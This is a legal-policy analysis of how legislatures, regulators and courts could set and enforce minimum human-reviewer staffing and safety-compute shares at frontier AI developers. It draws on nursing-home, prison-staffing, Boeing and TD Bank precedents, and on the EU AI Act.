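Kacsmaryk's point about needs would matter if the statute required oversight "appropriate to the risks of the developer's models," wording close to the EU code's. A flat requirement of 100 reviewers for every developer would not account for those risks. A judge like him would be much more likely to uphold a formula based on how many serious actions a developer's agents take. Strand would probably accept either the flat number or the formula on this point.

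Both judges interpreted the statute for themselves. Until 2024, federal courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so an agency that thinks "sufficient" means 100 reviewers has to persuade a judge that this is the best reading. But the Court also recognized that Congress can leave a choice to an agency, for instance with a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable."

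The court's role therefore depends on whether a flexible word like "sufficient" applies to the developer or to the agency. Under "A developer shall employ sufficient reviewers", the company has a duty, and a court can decide what that duty means. Under "The agency shall set a sufficient number of reviewers", the agency chooses the number, and a court would mainly check that it stayed within its power and reasoned sensibly.

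Whether the major questions doctrine applies would depend partly on the size of the requirement. The 960 reviewers in the earlier worked example would cost $144 million a year, so if ten developers each had to employ that many, the total would take about 30 years to reach $43 billion. A minimum share of compute could reach that total much sooner. Raising Anthropic's safety research from about 6 percent of its research compute to 25 percent of all its compute would have shifted nearly $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, five developers of that size would pass $43 billion in a little over two years.

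Cost was only one of Strand's reasons, and some of the others apply poorly to AI. Few frontier developers would close because of a staffing rule, and no state has a reviewer ratio that a federal one would displace. But Congress has considered frontier AI bills without passing one, which a challenger would surely mention. An agency relying on an old, general statute would run a serious risk of losing in court. A new statute that names staffing and compute would largely remove the problem, since it would provide the clear authorization the doctrine requires.

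### Why 25 percent and not 15

An agency with clear power to set the number must still examine the relevant evidence and connect it rationally to its choice. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The highway safety agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and the Supreme Court held that it had acted arbitrarily, in part because it never considered requiring airbags alone. Because the duty also applies when an agency repeals a number, it gives some protection to a minimum that a later administration dislikes.

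Neither nursing-home judge decided whether CMS had justified its minimum of 3.48 hours of care per resident per day. CMS's study would have helped the challengers somewhat, because it identified no natural cutoff. Courts don't usually require one, though, as long as the agency explains how much extra cost it accepted for how much extra safety. The agency doesn't have to prove that 25 percent is better than 24, but it should be able to explain why it rejected 15.

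The best record for a minimum share of compute would probably start with how much compute each oversight task needs. Suppose a two-year pilot shows that testing new models for dangerous abilities takes 8 percent of a typical developer's compute, investigating incidents takes 4 percent, research on monitoring the next models takes 9 percent, and a reserve for surprises takes 4 percent, for a total of 25 percent. With only 15 percent, the developer would have to give up the whole reserve and two thirds of the monitoring research. The agency could then show which dangers that research found in the pilot and what would have happened without it.

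The record should also state the cost. Ten percentage points of Anthropic's compute came to about $0.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The agency should explain why a cheaper rule, such as 15 percent combined with a duty to monitor every agent, wouldn't be enough. It should also publish its definitions and data for comment, answer the serious objections, and justify applying one percentage to companies with very different models.

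The existing proposals don't supply such a record. The AI Futures Project presents its 25 percent figure as an example, and Gan's results depend heavily on assumed starting risks. A court might accept a model like Gan's as one piece of evidence if the agency disclosed the assumptions and tested alternatives, but the agency would be unwise to rest a multibillion-dollar requirement on the model alone.

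Disclosure could produce better evidence before anyone sets a number. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group ARI, would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research. The reports would include the share of compute devoted to autonomous work and the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. After two years, a regulator could compare developers that review a lot with those that review little. The comparison would be rough, because companies with riskier models may also review more.

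### Constitutional objections

If Congress lets an agency set the number, the statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient, and the Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal law for failing it since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy program even though Congress had asked the agency to raise "sufficient" funds without capping the amount. The majority read "sufficient" as setting both a lower and an upper limit. Three justices dissented, so a careful drafter would still include a purpose, a list of factors and a maximum.

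The telephone agency also relied on a private organization's calculations, and the Court accepted this because the agency made the final decision. An AI regulator could likewise take advice on staffing from an embedded evaluator such as METR, but it shouldn't let METR set the number.

Companies might also claim that a minimum takes their property without compensation. Such claims rarely succeed against ordinary regulation, and a duty to spend money on safety in one's own business looks like ordinary regulation, much like a requirement to install a pollution filter. Forced transfers are riskier. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for raisin growers whom the government had required to set aside part of their crop. A developer that had to give its unused safety compute to outside researchers could make a similar argument, so the rule should let the company choose between transferring the compute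 and doing the research itself.

Requiring companies to publish code raises the same objection, because trade secrets can count as property. A regulator can weaken the objection by announcing the duty before companies do the research and by allowing redactions. A company would have a much stronger claim if the government promised secrecy and later broke that promise.

Publication can also raise free-speech objections. American courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make companies disclose plain facts about their services, such as the number of reviewers. A company's explanation of why it thinks 40 reviewers are enough is closer to opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A regulator could avoid most of this risk by publishing only the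 count and having the company submit its explanation in a confidential filing.

### What the European Commission could do

The EU's legislature can write a number into the AI Act, as it did when it required two people to confirm a biometric match. The Commission's powers are narrower. Under the EU treaties, legislators must decide the essential elements of a law themselves, but they can let the Commission supplement or amend the rest, or set uniform conditions for applying the law. The AI Act lets the Commission change one important number, the amount of training compute above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, but gives it no comparable power over reviewers or safety budgets.

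As adopted in 2024, the Act does offer some indirect routes, which officials would need to check against the 2026 amendments. The Commission can approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. It can also ask the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. If those bodies refuse or produce an inadequate standard, the Commission can adopt common specifications.

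Any of these documents could include the words "at least 40 reviewers," but probably none could make that number compulsory, because the Act generally lets a company prove by other means that it meets its duties. The Commission could plausibly present a minimum number of testing hours as a detail of Article 55's duty to evaluate models. A general headcount requirement would look more like a new obligation, which only the legislature can create.

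A number in a voluntary code can still have some force. A signatory with 25 reviewers would have to explain why it was 15 short, and the Commission could start its inquiries with that shortfall. But the company could also leave the code, and a demanding number would give others a reason not to sign, so the number is likely to end up near what most signatories already do. The breadth of the EU's rules would also make a flat headcount harder to defend as proportionate. As CSIS points out, the EU's thresholds are lower than American ones, and the Commission can designate smaller models directly.

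The Commission's strongest legal route to setting a number is probably a measure addressed to one company. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it, and it can fine a company that doesn't comply. If it found a thousand unread alerts, for example, it could request at least 40 reviewers until the backlog was gone. It would have to show that the request was proportionate, and the company could challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The number would be easier to justify than one for the whole industry because it would be based on evidence about a particular failure.

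### Wordings that could survive a challenge

The wording with the least legal risk is an express number:

> A covered developer shall keep at least two qualified human reviewers on duty at all times. The agency may by rule require a higher number.

The second sentence addresses the objection that defeated the registered-nurse requirement. The agency would still have to justify any increase, and a large one might need clearer authority than these few words provide, so the drafter should add factors for the agency to consider and a maximum. Getting the number enacted is harder. CSIS finds that the most burdensome state proposals on frontier AI have failed, while modest ones have become law.

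A legislature that doesn't know the right number can give an agency express power to choose it:

> The agency shall by rule set a minimum number of human reviewers for covered developers and a minimum share of compute that they must devote to safety work. The minimum share may not exceed 25 percent. In setting these minimums, the agency shall consider the severity of the risks, the volume of serious actions by AI systems, the proven accuracy of automated monitoring, and cost. It may set the same minimum for all developers even though their needs differ.

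This wording names staffing and compute, which should satisfy the major questions doctrine, and the 25 percent cap limits the delegation. The last sentence responds to the Texas ruling. "Shall" is better than "may," ideally with a deadline, because it is hard to make a reluctant agency use an optional power.

ARI's plan leaves this power unclear. Its regulator would set binding minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, within limits in the statute. One of the plan's tests of meaningful oversight is whether the volume of outputs allows a supervisor to check them substantively, which would be a good factor for setting a staffing minimum. But the plan doesn't expressly authorize the regulator to fix a headcount or a share of compute, and after the Iowa ruling a developer would argue that "adequate" standards don't clearly include either. The plan also bars standards from falling below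 the level of safety already set. A statute with that rule should explicitly allow the number of reviewers to fall when better software does the same job.

The last option leaves the first move to the developer:

> Each covered developer shall propose a number of human reviewers and show that it is adequate for the developer's systems. The agency shall approve, reject or change the proposal within 60 days. The developer shall maintain the approved number. Until the agency approves a number, the developer shall employ at least 40 reviewers.

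This fits the nursing-home rulings best. Each number would be based on the company's own circumstances, which answers Kacsmaryk's objection, and a similar duty to assess needs survived both Strand's review and the repeal. But the nursing-home version doesn't require government approval, so a home can write a poor assessment and operate under it until an inspector objects. The approval step, which resembles the newer nuclear staffing rules, turns the company's analysis into a binding number. Without the default of 40, a developer could gain months by filing a proposal it expects the agency to reject.

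## What courts can decide and order

Suppose the default of 40 reviewers becomes law and a developer employs only 25. The regulator can sue the developer. If the regulator does nothing, a citizen can try to sue the regulator. If an AI system hurts someone, the victim can sue the developer for damages, and shareholders can sue its directors. These suits face different obstacles, and in most of them the judge could not tell the developer how many people to hire.

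### When the regulator sues the developer

A judge can apply a law that sets a number of reviewers mostly by counting them. If the law instead requires "sufficient reviewers", the developer will argue that it had no fair notice, meaning that the law was too vague for a company to know whether it was complying.

After hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices but doesn't mention computer security. Wyndham argued that it hadn't had fair warning of what security the statute required. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead. It reasoned that a company needed only fair warning that its conduct might fall within the statute, and that Wyndham had little basis for claiming surprise after the second break-in. A developer with 25 reviewers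 and a thousand unread alerts would be in much the same position, while one with as many reviewers and no unread alerts would have a far better defense.

Writing the remedy may be harder than proving the violation. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonably designed" security program. Courts can punish a company for disobeying an order, so the order has to specify what the company must do, and "reasonably designed" was too vague. An order to employ "sufficient reviewers" would have the same defect. A regulator that sues under an open standard should therefore propose a specific number of reviewers and support it with workload data. Ideally it would have sent the developer that number in a warning letter months earlier, which would also answer the complaint about fair notice.

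### When a citizen sues the regulator

A regulator may choose not to sue, perhaps because it is short of staff or because the administration likes the company. A citizen who wants to force the regulator to act must first show standing, the right to bring the case. Federal courts require a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. A future injury must be imminent, or there must be at least a substantial risk that it will happen.

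Fear of an AI catastrophe is a weak basis for standing to sue. In 2006 a federal appeals court gave standing to an environmental group whose expert estimated that a government rule gave each member a lifetime risk of skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so two to four of them would probably develop it. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, might hurt nearly all of a group's members or none, and no expert could give a well-supported probability. A citizen who sued would also have to show that enforcement would lower the risk. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states lacked standing to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, largely because courts don't usually recognize an interest in having the law enforced against someone else.

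A drafter can avoid part of this problem by including a duty to publish. If the law entitles people to see reviewer counts and the regulator withholds them, someone who needs the figures has suffered a concrete injury. The Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in 1998 from voters who wanted a lobbying group's financial records. State courts also set their own rules on standing, and California's rules sometimes let any citizen sue to enforce a public duty.

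A citizen with standing then has to overcome the regulator's discretion. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and it refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The agency has to weigh its chances of winning, its other priorities and its limited staff, all of which it knows better than a judge does. A statute can rebut the presumption by setting rules for when the agency should act. For example, "the agency shall sue any developer with fewer than 40 reviewers" gives a court a standard to apply, which "the agency may sue" doesn't.

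The Court took a similar view of budgets in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had closed a program for disabled children in the Southwest to plan a nationwide one. Congress had funded the service with a lump sum that didn't mention the program, so the Court held that the choice was the agency's to make. If Congress gave an AI regulator $100 million for "AI safety" and the regulator spent nothing on inspections, a citizen would probably have no case. An appropriation of "$20 million for inspections" would be much harder to ignore.

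### "Ensure adequate oversight" and "inspect every developer yearly"

A federal statute lets courts compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed." The leading case on those words is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups wanted the Bureau of Land Management to protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles. Congress had told the bureau to manage those areas without impairing their suitability as wilderness.

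The Court agreed that this duty was mandatory but held that a judge can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. A judge who ordered compliance with a broad mandate would also have to decide whether the agency had complied, and would end up supervising its daily work. In *The Shrinking Scope of Judicial Review*, Konrad calls the holding a narrow reading of the statute.

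A regulator's duty to "ensure adequate oversight" at AI developers has the same weakness as the wilderness mandate. It sets an aim but names no specific step, so if the regulator does little, a judge can't easily identify what it failed to do. If the duty is to "inspect every developer yearly", a judge can check whether each inspection took place.

| Duty in the statute | What a federal court could probably order |
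|---|---|
| "Ensure adequate oversight at every developer" | Nothing specific |
| "Set a minimum number of reviewers within 12 months" | A rule containing some number, but not which number |
| "Inspect every developer yearly" | The overdue inspection, but not how thorough it must be |
| "Inspect every developer yearly, compare payroll with shift records, and issue a written decision on compliance" | All three steps, but not what the decision must be |

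The last version is also the safest because the statute defines agency action as a rule, order, license, sanction or relief, or something equivalent. An inspection isn't clearly any of these, so a regulator could argue that no court can compel one. A written decision on whether the developer complies looks much more like an order.

A regulator's own promises are even harder to enforce. The bureau's plan for part of Utah stated that one area "will be monitored and closed if warranted." The Supreme Court held that nobody could enforce this statement, partly because enforcement would predictably lead agencies to write vaguer plans. An AI regulator could therefore announce 12 inspections a year and carry out two, without a court ordering the other ten. The Court left open whether a duty to monitor would be enforceable if an agency put it in a regulation.

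### Asking for reasons in South Africa

South African judges review resource decisions more directly than American judges do, because their constitution requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to provide housing, health care and water. In 1997 the Constitutional Court refused to order dialysis for a dying man, because the hospital had too few machines and had applied its rationing rules fairly. In *Grootboom* (2000) it found a housing program unreasonable because the program made no provision for people in desperate need. Two years later, it ordered the government to lift a rule that only a few pilot sites could provide a drug that protects newborns from HIV. The manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years, so cost was a weak justification for the rule.

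South Africa's Constitutional Court has been reluctant to set amounts. In *Mazibuko* (2009), residents of Soweto asked for 50 liters of free water per person per day, twice what Johannesburg's policy assumed. The judges declined to set a figure, but they thought the city should be able to explain its policy and show that it was reconsidering it as circumstances changed. A court using this approach could ask an AI regulator why it required 25 reviewers and whether it had ignored the most dangerous systems, but it wouldn't order the regulator to require 40. South African courts apply this test to the state's constitutional duties, however, so it would be much harder to use against a private developer that underfunds oversight.

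### When a victim sues the developer

A person injured by an AI system doesn't have to rely on the regulator. She can sue the developer for negligence if it owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby harmed her.

American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it was expected to prevent. By that test, skipping the $10 million review in the earlier example would be careless. Showing that competitors are equally understaffed wouldn't help the developer much. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried radios. A legal minimum would also help the victim, since many states treat violating a safety statute as proof, or at least evidence, of carelessness.

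Causation is harder to prove. The victim usually has to show that proper oversight would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose the existing team misses a share *m*₀ of serious violations and a larger, adequate team would miss *m*₁. If the adequate team would also catch everything the existing team does, the chance that it would have caught a violation the existing team missed is (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / *m*₀.

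If better staffing raises the catch rate from 60 to 85 percent, the miss rate falls from 40 to 15 percent, so better staffing would have caught 62.5 percent of the violations that got through. The victim should win on this point. If the catch rate rises only to 75 percent, she loses, even though more reviewers would have stopped 37.5 percent of those violations. Tests with planted cases could supply these figures, but a developer has a reason not to run them unless the law requires it, because the results could help a victim win.

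*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, comes close to this kind of claim. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide plead negligence, among other claims. They allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing, and that its systems flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm but nobody intervened. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot repeatedly directed him to seek help. In a case over a Character.AI chatbot, a federal judge in Florida let a negligence claim proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

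Both cases mainly concern how the companies designed their products and warned users about them. The Raine family's complaint is more relevant to staffing, because flags that nobody acted on may mean too few people were reading them. OpenAI could answer that it never designed those flags to prompt human review. Even a complete win on negligence would normally produce only damages, though the family has also asked for quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

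### When a shareholder sues the directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where courts normally leave spending decisions to a company's directors under the business judgment rule. If directors consider a report recommending 100 reviewers and approve 40, a judge won't replace that number with one the judge thinks is better.

The main exception comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company's illegal payments to doctors. As Delaware's supreme court later restated the rule, directors are liable if they never tried to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Shareholders must prove bad faith, not just poor judgment.

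In 2019 the same court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety, which was central to the business. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes. An AI company's directors would be exposed to the same kind of claim if the board never received reports on dangerous behavior by the company's models.

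Underfunding alone gives shareholders a weak claim under *Caremark*, because a board that receives even a short safety report every quarter has a reporting system, however few reviewers the company employs. Shareholders have a better case if the reports show a thousand serious alerts going unread and the directors do nothing for a year. Their case is much better if the law requires 40 reviewers and the board knowingly keeps 25, because Delaware law doesn't treat deliberate lawbreaking as a business judgment. *Caremark* can therefore give some help in enforcing a legal minimum, but it can't create one. Any damages usually go to the company rather than to the victims.

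Both developers are public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law limits shareholders' power to challenge how they do so. It protects an informed and disinterested decision about the balance unless no person of sound judgment would have made it, and it allows only investors with a substantial stake to sue over the balance. No Delaware court appears to have applied either duty to a frontier developer's spending on oversight.

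### Fuller's argument

Even a judge with a proper claimant and a clear violation may be badly placed to decide how a company should divide its staff and chips. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the classic argument for this view in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Courts differ from other ways of making decisions because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments.
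2. Taking part in this way means little unless the judge decides by some principle that both sides can argue about.
3. In some disputes, every choice changes what the best answer is to all the others. Fuller called these disputes polycentric and compared them to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in the rest.
4. Such a decision affects many people who aren't in court, and neither they nor the judge can foresee how.
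5. A judge who decides it anyway lacks the arguments that make adjudication worthwhile, so managers or negotiators should decide it.

One of Fuller's examples was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. Whether one museum should have the Renoir depends on whether it also gets the Cézanne, and the same is true of the other paintings.

A court order on oversight staffing at an AI developer would affect customers, researchers and engineers who are not parties to the case. If a judge orders the company to assign 100 engineers to review, it may have to take them from security. If the company installs a better monitor, it may need only 50 reviewers, but the monitor would use chips that safety researchers wanted.

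Fuller accepted that almost every dispute is polycentric to some degree, meaning that a decision on one point affects many others, and that the degree is what matters. Courts routinely award damages for breach of contract, even though an award can bankrupt a supplier and hurt its workers. A statute that sets a number for oversight capacity avoids most of his objection to courts deciding such disputes, because the legislature has already made the tradeoffs. The objection is stronger when the statute requires only "sufficient" capacity and a judge has to choose the number.

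### Three prison cases with numbers

American judges have done this in prisons, which are highly interconnected institutions. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld an order that California cut its prison population to 137.5 percent of capacity within two years, which meant 38,000 to 46,000 fewer prisoners. The prisons had been operating at nearly 200 percent, and prisoners weren't getting adequate medical or mental health care. The order affected police, county jails and the public, none of whom controlled the litigation. But it let the state decide whether to meet the limit by building prisons, transferring prisoners or releasing them. California got below the limit in 2015, after the lower court had extended its deadline.

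In the case usually called *Braggs v. Dunn*, a trial judge found Alabama's mental health care for prisoners unconstitutional in 2017. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Dunn et al v. Thomas et al*, the prison commissioner himself described understaffing and overcrowding as a "two-headed monster." In 2021 the district court counted at least 27 more suicides and identified the shortage of correctional officers as their common factor. It ordered the state to fill every "mandatory and essential" post by July 2025, with the number of posts set by the most recent staffing analysis.

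In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the finding of liability and most of the remedy but reversed that staffing order. Judge Jordan (2026), in *Dunn v. Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections*, explained that the "essential" posts included jobs running recreation and job training. A federal statute on prison lawsuits allows only the least intrusive order needed to correct the violation, which in this case concerned mental health care. The court also struck down a requirement for suicide-proof cells that went beyond the constitutional minimum and adopted best practice. Reformers quoted in News From The States' *Federal court ruling on Alabama prison mental health care* (2026) expect that the state may now be able to hire fewer officers.

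Jordan used the connections between prisons as a reason for a broader order, which is nearly the reverse of Fuller's advice. Five prisons had enough mental health staff in 2021, but he accepted that the order should cover them too, because otherwise the state could fix a shortage at one prison by taking staff from another. A judge could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer's subsidiaries.

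### California's vacancy limit

*Coleman v. Newsom* is the closest parallel to a legal minimum for AI reviewer staffing. California prisoners sued in 1990 over mental health care and won in 1995. In 2002 the court limited vacancies among psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers to 10 percent. It later measured those vacancies against the state's own 2009 staffing plan, so if the plan called for 200 psychologists, the state had to employ at least 180.

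The state never fully met the limit. In 2023 the trial judge announced that fines would accumulate for every month it fell short, and in June 2024 she held three officials in contempt. Law360's *Calif. Sanctioned $111M In 30-Year Prison Staffing Case* puts the fines at about $111.9 million and reports that the overall vacancy rate was above 29 percent, compared with 25 percent in the early 1990s.

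An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in March 2025. In *Coleman v. Newsom*, Judge Smith (2025) rejected two defenses that an AI developer would surely try. One was that California had substantially complied. The state had raised pay and expanded remote treatment, but the defense required it to show that it had taken every reasonable step and missed the target only slightly. Staff testified about heavy paperwork and offices in windowless converted cells, and applicants had dropped out because recruiters were slow to contact them. The vacancy rate for psychologists never fell below 35 percent in the 14 months before the ruling.

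The state also argued that a national shortage made compliance impossible, but its own economist would not say so. There was evidence that the state needed only 63 more social workers and 18 more medical assistants to reach the limit in those jobs, and Smith held that difficulty and expense do not make compliance impossible. A frontier developer claiming a shortage of qualified reviewers would have an even weaker argument, since it can pay far more than a prison.

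The trial judge had fined the state twice the average salary for each unfilled job above the limit. On appeal, Smith thought it reasonable to take away what the state saved by not hiring, but sent the rest of the fine back because the trial judge hadn't explained the doubling. According to the Prison Law Office's *Coleman v. Newsom*, the parties then agreed to spend part of the money on bonuses for clinicians.

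Contempt didn't solve the staffing problem. In August 2025 the court put the prisons' mental health system under a receiver, an outside manager with power to run it, as Sharman (2025) reports in *Ousted BOP Director Appointed Receiver for CDCR Mental Health Care*. The Office of the Receiver's *Receiver's First Quarterly Report* (2026) still treats 90 percent staffing at every prison as a goal. The office spent about $1 million in its first four months, mostly on its own salaries. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Addressing Chronic Vacancies in Prison Mental Health Care* (February 2026) described the vacancies as chronic.

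Fuller was partly right. The judges could set a numerical limit, determine whether the state had met it, and punish the state when it hadn't. But to do so they had to act like managers, using negotiated plans, appointed experts and eventually a receiver, much as Fuller had predicted. After more than 20 years, it was still easier for the court to enforce the limit than for the state to meet it. But the limit was of some use, since by 2024 the state had roughly met it for psychiatrists, whose vacancy rate in 2008 had been between 30 and 54 percent.

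### Horne v. Flores and the danger of watching the budget

Two years before the California population ruling, the Supreme Court warned lower courts against focusing too narrowly on funding. Families in Nogales, Arizona, had sued under a federal statute that requires schools to take "appropriate action" to help children who don't speak English. In 2000 a judge found that the state's funding for these children was not rationally related to the cost of teaching them. The state didn't fix the problem and accumulated more than $20 million in fines, at up to $2 million a day.

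In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), a 5–4 majority held that the lower courts had focused too narrowly on funding. Nogales had since adopted a new method of teaching English and reorganized its schools, and Congress had changed federal education law. The majority said the courts should have asked whether these changes meant that students learning English were now getting appropriate help, whatever the budget was. The dissenters replied that the case had always been about money, so the judges naturally asked whether the state had provided it.

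Suppose a statute requires "appropriate oversight" of an AI system, and a judge decides that this means 100 reviewers. Two years later, the developer has 60 reviewers and much better software. Under *Horne*, the judge should reconsider the order if the developer can show that its oversight is now appropriate. If the legislature had required 100 reviewers, the developer could not make this argument, because employing them would be the legal duty itself.

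The Coleman order largely avoided treating staff numbers as an end in themselves, because the court had evidence that vacancies were cutting prisoners off from treatment and that incidents of self-harm had risen. A regulator suing an AI developer would need comparable evidence, such as a rise in missed violations when the queue grows.

### What an order against a developer would need

The prison judges began with proof that the defendants had broken the law. In Alabama, the trial on liability took seven weeks and led to a 302-page decision. Nobody has a constitutional right to well-supervised AI, so without a statute there may be no violation for a court to correct.

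The judges also took their staffing numbers from others. California's came from the state's own staffing plan, and Alabama proposed that outside experts monitor it, admitting that it couldn't monitor itself alone. An AI developer may have no settled list of reviewer posts for a judge to enforce, but the approval rule described earlier would create one before any lawsuit. A court's monitor can also stay when the defendant wants her gone, unlike an evaluator the developer has invited in.

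Courts would need to base contempt fines on something other than what a developer saves by understaffing. A developer that is 15 reviewers short, at $150,000 a year each, saves $187,500 a month. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue receives that much about every five minutes, so a fine equal to the savings would not push it to comply. Judges can set larger fines to force compliance, but they have to justify the amount based on the harm and the defendant's resources. Those factors should support a much larger fine for a frontier developer.

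Instead of ordering a developer to hire more reviewers, a court could cap the number of agents it runs, as with the prison population cap. In the earlier worked example, 200 reviewers on duty covered 30,000 agents, or 150 agents each. If a developer had only 120 on duty, the order could limit it to 18,000 agents until it found more. The developer couldn't claim that compliance was impossible, because it can switch agents off the same day, while a state can't reduce its prison population that quickly. The judge would still need access to the developer's logs, because it could hide agents in a subsidiary. The judge would also have to specify which agents count toward the cap and, based on Alabama's appeal, should probably exclude agents unrelated to the violation.

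## Settlements and developers' own promises as sources of binding numbers

A judge who orders a developer to hire a set number of reviewers or cap how many agents it runs needs a proven violation and has to defend the number on appeal. The number is easier to defend if the developer has accepted it. A developer might accept a number in a settlement after something has gone wrong, or announce one voluntarily and become legally bound by it.

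### Boeing's $455 million

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States because its employees had deceived the aviation regulator about the flight-control system later implicated in the crashes. In January 2021 they agreed to defer the case for three years. In return, Boeing had to pay penalties and compensation and run a compliance program designed to prevent fraud, but the agreement set no minimum budget for the program.

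In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and in May the prosecutors declared that Boeing had broken the agreement. They acknowledged that the company had improved its program considerably but said it hadn't extended the program far enough into its factories. Boeing had found in its own assessments that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver unsafe planes, yet senior executives prioritized keeping planes moving through the factory. The prosecutors could enforce such an open-ended standard because the agreement let them decide whether Boeing had met it.

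The next version, the Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), would have required Boeing to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety during three years of probation. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024. He objected that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor (Durkin Richer, Associated Press) and that Boeing could veto the government's choice (The Texas Lawbook). The parties then negotiated the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), which kept the $455 million requirement but dropped the guilty plea.

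| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending | None | $455 million over three years | $455 million from July 2024 until at least May 2027 |
| Outside check | None | Monitor chosen by the government | Consultant proposed by Boeing, approved by prosecutors |
| Public reporting | None | Summary of the monitor's annual report | None, unless prosecutors decide otherwise |
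| Who can act on a breach | Prosecutors | Prosecutors and the court | Prosecutors |

The sum stayed the same while the means of enforcing it got weaker.

Boeing's $455 million commitment is also smaller than it looks. The plea agreement describes it as about 75 percent more per year than Boeing had planned to spend on corporate compliance in 2024. That implies a planned budget of about $87 million a year, or $260 million over three years, so the increase is about $195 million. But the money can also go to quality and safety, which are much larger activities at an aircraft maker, and the clause in the 2025 agreement doesn't require the spending to be new. If the wages of existing quality inspectors count, paying 1,500 of them $100,000 a year would account for nearly all of the commitment. A settlement with an AI developer should therefore require a stated increase over an audited baseline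 for the same activities.

Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* asked, before the final text was available, whether earlier spending would count. The final text counts spending back to July 24, 2024, ten months before the parties signed. It also covers smaller details that a drafter could easily miss. Boeing can count what it spends on carrying out the consultant's recommendations, but not the consultant's fees.

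Boeing must send prosecutors proof of its spending at least every six months. The consultant assesses the anti-fraud program but does not review engineering or manufacturing decisions. If Boeing falls short, prosecutors can, at their sole discretion, extend the agreement by up to a year or revive the criminal case. The agreement sets no fixed penalty for each dollar Boeing fails to spend. Boeing has already agreed to pay the maximum fine for the original offense, so the threat of prosecution comes mainly from a conviction and any new charges.

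O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he agreed with victims' families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability." The families asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) treated agreements not to prosecute as contracts and held that the court had no power under the victims' rights statute to review the merits of the dismissal. The ruling became final in June 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. If an AI developer made a similar deal and prosecutors chose not to enforce the number in it, people harmed by the developer's systems probably couldn't enforce it themselves.

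### A flat budget as evidence against TD Bank

American banks must maintain a program against money laundering, but the law sets no minimum budget for it. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate reports and fail to maintain an "adequate" program, according to the Department of Justice's *TD Bank N.A. plea agreement* (2025).

The Department of Justice's *Information* (2024) charging TD Bank's US parent company describes a "flat cost paradigm," an internal expectation that no budget, including the one for stopping money laundering, would grow from year to year. The bank grew quickly, but from 2014 to 2022 it made no substantive update to its software for detecting suspicious transactions. It monitored only about 8 percent of its transaction volume. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

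Keeping the budget flat helped the prosecutors present the failure as willful, though it isn't a crime in itself, because the bank knew its monitoring was inadequate and held spending down anyway. Regulators, internal auditors and consultants had warned TD repeatedly. In 2013, when the bank paid penalties over an earlier failure, the head of the Treasury's financial crimes office criticized its "poorly resourced and trained staff." According to the Toronto-Dominion Bank's *6-K Current report (foreign)*, the plea lists the flat spending rule among the facts that made the offense pervasive.

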